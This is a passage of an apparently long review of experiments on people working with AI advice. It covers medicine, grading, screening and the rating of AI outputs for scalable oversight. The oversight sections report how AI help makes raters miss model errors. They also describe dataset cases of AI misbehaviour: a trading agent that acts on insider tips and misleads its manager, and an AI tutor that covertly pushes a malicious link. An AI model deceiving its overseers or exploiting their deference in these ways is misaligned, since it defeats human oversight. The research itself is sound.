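| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.6% | Show it |
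| 1.1 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% | Let the AI decide |

The weakest AI does harm because it has little to add and the person counts the shared evidence twice. The strongest AI does better alone because the person still gives full weight to their own evidence, which is weaker than the AI's. For someone with no awareness, it is best to hide the AI's answer when its capability is below (β + 2λ − 2)/β times the person's, which is 0.80 times here. Above about 1.07 times, it is best to let the AI decide alone. Showing the answer is best only between these two thresholds, and that range widens as the overlap shrinks.

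Lower trust reduces the harm because the person gives less weight to the repeated evidence. At a trust of 0.5, the AI becomes worth showing at a capability of 0.60 instead of 0.80. Training people to fully trust a weak, redundant AI would therefore make them less accurate. With a strong AI, though, low trust reduces accuracy.

The losses in this example are small. At this level of overlap and trust, no AI could lower the person's accuracy by more than about one percentage point on average, so double-counting alone would not produce the collapse that some experiments have found on cases where the AI is wrong. Overlap has a larger effect on the gains. If the person works with an AI that is right only 73.6% of the time but shares just 30% of its evidence with them, the pair reaches 80.0% in the model. With the equally skilled AI in the table, they reach only 76.6%. In Wharton Human AI Research's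 *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring likewise says that a slightly weaker AI may help a team more if its information is independent of what people already see. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a similar model and also separates the two ways overlap hurts the team, by leaving the AI less to add and by letting the person count shared evidence twice.

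Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence, and answered again after seeing a response from one of two older language models. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, the workers reached 85.1%, but the AI alone would have scored 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they scored 79.5% and the AI 78.7%, too close to tell which did better. The workers' estimated trust in the AI was 0.285, close to the weight that radiologists gave their AI.

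That figure is consistent with the reasoning tests, where people usually accepted the chatbot's answer. People can follow an AI most of the time and still give it too little weight if it is much more accurate than they are. The ChatBench workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, but a rule that used only their stated confidence and the AI's record on each question would have followed it in 92% and scored 2.6 points higher. For Llama, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers, who could also read the answer and judge its reasoning.

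ChatBench provides little evidence about correlation neglect. Its data rule out complete neglect, but the overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too small to show precisely how aware of it the workers were. The model also sets one policy for a whole task, while the radiologists' results vary from case to case. Their AI helped when its predictions were confident and hurt when they were uncertain, which suggests hiding only the uncertain ones, although experts may react in their own way to an AI that abstains.

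### Nurses with a misleading prediction

In a study described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient. They chose cases on which an AI did very well, moderately well or very badly. Every display included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. One version had no AI, another added the AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, a third marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, and a fourth gave both the prediction and the marks.

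The study measured performance by how much more concern participants showed for patients who had an emergency than for those who didn't. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of 100% would mean that they were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger fall would mean that they were more concerned about patients without an emergency.

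The nurses had the means to catch these errors. Without the AI, they easily handled some of the cases it got wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that wrong predictions misled the nurses even when the accompanying data did not support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says it overwhelmed any effect of the marks. Marks without a prediction influenced people in the same way as predictions, but less strongly.

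Like the pair in the 100-case example, the participants and the AI had different strengths, but the participants lost theirs whenever the AI gave the opposite answer. Morey and colleagues suggest that the AI's prediction changed how the participants thought about the patient, and don't think the participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. If that explanation is right, the cause differs from the cognitive surrender that Shaw and Nave describe, and asking nurses to try harder would not help much.

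The study doesn't show what effect the tool would have on a real ward. The largest losses come from the worst predictions, so the overall effect depends on how often those occur. Most of the 462 participants were undergraduates and only 12 were licensed nurses, so the results also provide little evidence about experienced staff.

Experience did help radiologists catch an AI's errors in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. They gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating of how suspicious each one looked, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. When the suggestion was wrong,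 the very experienced group was therefore right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still chose the wrong rating over half the time. The gap between each group's two figures overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help from correct ones. These results are compatible with the chest X-ray results, in which experience didn't predict who gained from AI, because an expert may catch more of an AI's errors but have less to learn from its correct answers.

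### Teachers and a grade of five out of ten

People may let an AI's error stand because it came from an AI, or because any suggested answer influences them. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these two explanations by changing only the stated source of the suggestion. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. Each teacher saw one of two versions and then gave their own grade. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2.

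The teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so they needed only simple arithmetic to find the fair grade. The table shows how far their grades were, on average, from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

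Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the error 22% larger in the harsh version, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their age, subject and usual strictness. Without that adjustment, the two averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

The suggested grade seems to have mattered much more than its source. Teachers who believed that a colleague had marked the work too harshly still ended up 1.38 points from a grade they could have worked out exactly. The study had no group that graded without a suggestion, so some of this distance may come from teachers' own views about how to mark. The lenient errors were larger than the harsh ones under both labels, so teachers dealt with leniency badly, and equally badly whoever had suggested the grade.

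In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the harsh result to people reading strictness in an AI as competence. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have chosen the rating to justify that grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more competent.

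The effect of the label was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, but close to zero among the others. Some of these groups' results overlap too much to be sure that they differ, so they don't firmly support the claim, which some have drawn from them, that the keenest users of AI are the worst at checking it. An earlier medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference*, found that bad advice made people less accurate whether or not it carried an AI label. Deference to a ready-made answer therefore appears in both studies, but the teachers' extra deference to AI is modest and may depend on the task.

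### How a Swedish trial divided the reading

The experiments above gave one professional an AI's opinion and changed nothing else about the job. A Swedish trial of breast screening also used the AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this arrangement with the usual one, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI-supported arrangement and 52,872 to standard reading.

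The software first gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each examination with a low or intermediate score, and two read each one with a high score. The radiologists also had the software's findings to help them. About 90% of examinations went to only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This cut the reading work by 44%.

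The table combines results from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
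| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group found more cancers with less work and without raising more false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory study can give, because the study included real patients in an ordinary screening programme and followed them to find cancers that the readers had missed.

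However, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The trial was designed to show that the rate of these cancers was no worse with AI, and it did. Some of the extra cancers found at screening would probably have surfaced years later, when treatment is harder, but others might never have caused harm. We can't tell from the trial's detection figures how many there were of each.

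The result doesn't contradict the chest X-ray experiment, because the Swedish trial compared two ways of organising the reading. It did not measure how the AI would have scored alone or how well each radiologist used its advice. The programme could have improved even if its radiologists made all the errors that Agarwal and colleagues describe, because the software assigned the second reader to the cases most likely to contain cancer. The chest radiologists also benefited most from the AI's confident all-clears, and nearly all women in a screening programme are healthy.

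Keeping the opinions separate until the end also avoids double-counting. In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, the AI read each mammogram separately and the radiologists did not see its result. A case with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader* reports that this found more cancers than two radiologists alone. The radiologists still had to weigh the AI's opinion in the discussion, but they had already formed their own.

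### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

Reviewers may also come to depend on an AI and do worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, which they used in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

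The doctors may have lost some of their skill, which is the usual reading, but the study can't rule out other changes over the same period. Nobody assigned patients to the periods before and after AI at random, and no centre without AI served as a comparison. The doctors were also busier, and doctors who hurry may find fewer growths. Counting the AI-assisted examinations, the number in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have kept the skill but grown used to the software's prompts and stopped searching as hard. That would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but the patients' results would be the same in the meantime.

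The study is a reason to measure what happens when the AI is unavailable, but it doesn't show that doctors should avoid AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where randomised trials give the strongest evidence of benefit. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. There is a similar concern that programmers who use AI could lose skills.

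Reviewers' attention can also fade while the AI is on. Cachon, an operations professor who appears with Moehring in the discussion at Wharton Human AI Research, points out that careful checking finds fewer errors as an AI improves. Employers therefore have to pay more to keep people checking properly, and a better AI can make oversight harder.

### The wider pattern

The largest synthesis of such experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

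The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the difference also arises because the combination is compared with whichever was more accurate alone. A person who is better than the AI can gain from any advice that is sometimes right, while a person who is worse also has to avoid overriding the AI's correct answers.

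Human-AI combinations also did worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks. They showed a small gain on creative tasks, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and nearly all the experiments predate the wide use of language models, so the averages describe advice from classifiers much better than they describe work with a chatbot or an agent.

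More recent evidence on breast screening suggests that a single average may not be very informative. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the Swedish trial with two other prospective studies and reports a 13% higher detection rate with AI, with a range from 17% lower to 55% higher. It advises against using this figure because the AI had a different role in each study. In the Swedish trial, the AI sorted examinations and advised the radiologists. The ScreenTrustCAD comparison used an AI that replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was about the same. In a Korean programme that normally uses one radiologist per examination, the AI advised that radiologist, and detection rose by 13.8%.

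## Raters who check AI outputs with AI help

AI developers pay people to judge what their models produce. These raters check facts, compare answers and look for harmful behaviour, and developers use their judgements to test and train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, a model learns to produce the outputs that raters prefer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that if raters reward answers that merely look good, the model learns to produce such answers.

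Rating gets harder as models improve, because their outputs get longer and more complex and the models come to know more than the raters. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and one proposed solution is to give raters an AI assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises mixed results. AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but they sometimes describe problems that don't exist. In tests of four oversight games, oversight succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

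*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant. Such deference would matter more in rating than in medicine. A patient loses nothing if a doctor copies an AI that is right, but a developer pays raters for judgements it couldn't get from the AI. The share of the AI's errors that raters catch therefore matters more than their overall accuracy.

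### Three answers or a list of subtasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Other items tested factual knowledge or reasoning. The researchers looked for tasks on which AI models were right less than 70% of the time, because combining two judges' answers helps little if one judge is nearly perfect.

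Three people rated each item without help, and three more rated it with each of two kinds of help. Each panel's answer was the most common answer among its three raters.

In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its three most likely answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw them in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that they wouldn't simply choose the answer it rated most likely. In the second kind, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final response for the rater to review.

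| Kind of help | Items | Correct alone | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The totals barely moved because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and its help raised accuracy on those by 7.3 points, which raised overall accuracy by 4.8 points. On the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points. The net loss was only 0.8 points, but the panels no longer made over 40% of the corrections they would have made alone. Panels with help also rejected fewer unsafe plans. Unaided panels rejected 89.7% of detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot, compared with 81.2% when they saw three answers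 and 84.9% when they worked through subtasks.

Shi and colleagues had hoped that a list of alternatives would help raters notice when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong, but it rarely did. When the right answer was on the list but Sonnet had not ranked it first, raters who chose from the list picked it only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. As a rough comparison, unaided panels correctly answered about 28% and 36% of the questions Sonnet got wrong in those two sets. Raters couldn't see how Sonnet ranked the answers, so its written reasons probably persuaded them.

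In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but denied acting directly on them. The dataset labels this report as not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Three other raters saw an argument that the agent was hiding the true basis for the trade and a weaker argument that it had partly disclosed that basis. All three called the report deceptive, but with less confidence than the unaided raters.

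The effects varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the three answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that needed a web search. Much of that drop probably occurred because Sonnet couldn't search the web when it advised raters, though it could when it answered the same questions alone. This difference also makes the table harder to interpret, because "Sonnet wrong" refers to the answer Sonnet gave alone, which may differ from the advice raters saw.

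### Limits of the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate online studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people did the unaided rating for the household robot. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect who took part. However, a more skilled group should do better both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. The groups with help did better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if the help had pulled them towards the AI's answers.

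The study can't show which kind of help is better, because each used a different model. The raters came from an online pool of people who do AI tasks, so specialists might catch more errors. At first, the researchers' software discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings on one factual dataset because of their format, but only 0.08% of the ratings made with subtasks. Correcting this removed most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset.

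### Choosing between two answers

A developer can also leave raters unaided and later choose between their answer and the AI's. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Always choosing correctly between them would therefore give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. A second AI would be less useful than people for this, even if it were more accurate, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same items. Panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

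Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to choose between its answer and a human one. They checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. Their AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for panels of people. They accepted the AI's verdict unless its confidence was 62% or lower, which left 280 sentences for people to judge. People got 71.3% of those right, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

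Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% by also showing raters the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not its verdict. This stopped helping as the raters improved with practice.

Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the panel's, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. One kind took whichever answer had the higher confidence, another used the panel's answer when the AI's confidence was low, and the third used both confidence scores to predict who was right. Even the best rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the panel. Over all the test items, the most that any rule gained for Sonnet with unaided panels was 0.9 points out of a possible 12.

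The rules failed mainly because confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement within human panels. Adjusting the scores to match average accuracy doesn't solve this. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to replace because they are all the same.

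The AI was confident in many of the errors that people could have corrected. In 39 cases involving unsafe tasks for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the panel was right, and the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer in every case. An unsure AI is also a poor sign that people know better, because a question may be hard for both. When Sonnet's answers were split, people were right in 33 of the disagreements on culture questions and Sonnet in 17, but on reasoning puzzles Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11. With Gemini, the rule that used both confidence scores chose the AI's answer every time.

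These rules worked less well when the raters had AI help. The rules already chose the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so raters who agreed with the AI when it was right added little. Raters were still needed to disagree when it was wrong. In the insider-trading case, Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a rule to send the item to people. Unaided raters would have corrected the error, but raters who had seen Sonnet's three answers would have kept it.

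### Why subtasks did less harm in an earlier study

Subtasks had looked safer a few months earlier, when Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the method in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their AI, GPT-5-mini, scored 68.9%, while unaided panels of raters scored 49.9%. They tested help only on questions where the AI was least confident. Some raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, and others worked on subtasks. The table shows accuracy on the 122 test questions.

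| | Alone | Two answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

The two answers helped people when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, noting that raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong. The evidence for overreliance is weaker than in the later study, because accuracy didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong. However, it couldn't have fallen much, since people working alone had answered fewer than one in five of those questions correctly.

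Subtasks made no significant difference in either row, so they caused less overreliance partly because they had little effect. GPT-5-mini, not the rater, combined the subtask answers into a final answer. On the deception questions, every final answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

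The later study may have had a worse result because Gemini had already filled in most of the subtasks. On the culture questions, it answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater none to fill in. But GPT-5-mini answered about 80% of the subtasks in the earlier study, so this can explain only part of the difference.

The answers Gemini filled in may matter more. Shi and colleagues had fixed the gardening problem by making the model tie each subtask to the overall question. In two of the three subtask examples they describe, one subtask was the overall question itself, "Which option is better overall?", with Gemini's answer already entered, so raters in effect saw the AI's verdict. In one of these examples, all three raters with AI help followed it to the wrong answer, even though they spent between 57 and 347 seconds on the question. The unaided raters all answered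 correctly and took at most 80 seconds. Three examples can't show how common this was, and the models and the selection of questions had also changed.

The third example shows that people can also rely too much on parts of an answer. The question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a set number of years after those of two other people. Gemini could answer correctly but didn't show its conclusion. Each of the three raters built on a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

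### Answer if I know, otherwise defer

More encouragingly, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They partly attributed this to participants' tactics, such as cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggest that a simpler strategy contributed, in which participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

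On general-knowledge questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read, where few could have known the answer in advance. This fits the simple strategy but doesn't prove it, because people may also send more messages about harder questions.

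The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. The model gets 28 of those 40 right and 42 of the other 60, for a total of 70. By answering the 40 and copying the rest, the person scores 82 and catches 12 of the model's 30 errors. A better model gets all 40 right and 54 of the other 60. The same person now scores 94, the same as the model alone. Deferring is still a sensible way to get answers, but it no longer provides any oversight because the person catches none of the model's six errors.

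*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, describes an experiment that made this strategy hard to use. The 192 participants were given questions that few could answer unaided, about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After talking with a model that was right 75% of the time, they were right 71% of the time. Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer by questioning the model, or both.

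Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right more often than the other participants when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison on the model's errors, so that result needs further testing.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI chatbots and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was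 right on 75% of the questions.

After this research, participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as if they had copied GPT-4's answers. On average, the research made them more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. Half of them also had a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them investigate each answer, but the lists didn't improve their accuracy. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions about the twelve wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

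Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so confidence can reasonably rise in a single case, but average confidence in wrong answers should not rise. Suppose a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If it finds nothing against an answer that was 75% likely to be right, that answer is then 81% likely to be right. Over ten wrong answers, confidence rises to 81% for seven and drops to zero for three, so the average falls from 75% to 57%. An average rise suggests that participants overlooked contradictions or read too much into not finding any. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

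Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. The participants' comments support this explanation, but lack of expertise probably contributed too, since someone who doesn't understand evidence law may read a contradiction without recognising it. There were only twelve wrong answers, so the result may also depend on how misleading the available sources were. The researchers note that their methods were simple and that expert judges might do better.

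People sometimes lose less than this when they work with an AI that is better than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes reviewers checking the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. The AI was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers with AI help accepted some wrong recommendations they would have avoided alone, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. They did better than the AI alone on most requirements. They judged each requirement separately, which may have made errors easier to spot than in a single verdict on a long conversation.

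## How an AI's explanations, doubts and abstentions change reliance

How an AI presents an answer can change how often people accept it, even when the answer itself stays the same. An AI can give an answer alone, add reasons, links or a confidence score, or decline to answer. Designers have long hoped that explanations would help people catch errors, since a bad reason ought to expose a wrong answer.

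Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people, who judged beer or book reviews or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it gave reasons for the AI's answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

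On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Earlier studies had credited explanations with raising accuracy, but in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people, so people could have improved just by following its answers more often. In those studies, the AI alone would have scored higher than people did with its explanations.

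The book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were on book reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the clear mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people choose whether to check an AI's answer, and that the explanations in earlier studies had not made checking much easier. For example, reading an AI's argument about a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. In their five experiments, a simulated AI helped 731 people find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers on harder mazes, but not on easy ones.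 Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

The disagreement is largely about how many real tasks resemble a maze. If an AI only names an exit, the person has to solve the maze to check it, but if the AI draws a route, they can just look for a place where the line crosses a wall. They don't need any other information to check the route, whereas a written argument about history or medicine usually rests on further claims that the reader would have to look up.

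Links to sources can help with that. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The AI answered half of them correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the right final answer.

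| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Explanations also discouraged further questions. After a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people who saw no explanation would have asked a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw one.

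The best combination depends on the AI's accuracy. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to other AIs, the explanation would raise their overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, but they would still catch a smaller share of its errors.

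The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from AI systems. People opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases that included them. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

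Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, a reader needed only simple arithmetic to spot the error about Brazil, so accepting that answer was overreliance by either standard.

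*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for checking AI answers against a document, also found that explanations increased reliance. People accepted more answers when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the document, although they trusted the explanation no more than the document. Having an explanation seems to have made them trust the AI that produced the answer.

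Showing more of an AI's internal workings can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice that they overrode (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

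Some participants also saw the two assessments separately. When these agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. Total accuracy rose by nearly four points because the AI was usually right. Yet its advice was no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Since both assessments came from the same model, participants may have made the same mistake as the radiologists who counted an X-ray twice, although the study can't establish why they followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed.

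When the two assessments conflicted, showing them barely changed the share of the AI's errors that people caught, which was 46.2% without the separate assessments and 46.7% with them. The display did not explain what a conflict meant, and participants never learned whether the AI had been right, so they could not find out whether conflicts were a useful warning.

### Stated uncertainty

A more direct way to warn people is to say that an answer may be wrong, and people respond strongly to such wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began with "I'm completely sure it's".

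Expressing doubt can reduce overreliance only if the AI expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than its right ones. Otherwise people reject both. Doubt can be a weak signal of error. In Shi and colleagues' work with raters, Sonnet was often confident in errors that people could have corrected.

The way an AI displays its doubt matters too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right on four. Participants could open links or search the web before answering. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw the same answers with one of these displays:

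- A single uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- A diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each.
- Red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The red shading made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because a few red words make the rest of the text look safe. But the probability of a word depends on phrasing as well as fact, so a model may split probability between two synonyms while giving a high probability to a false name.

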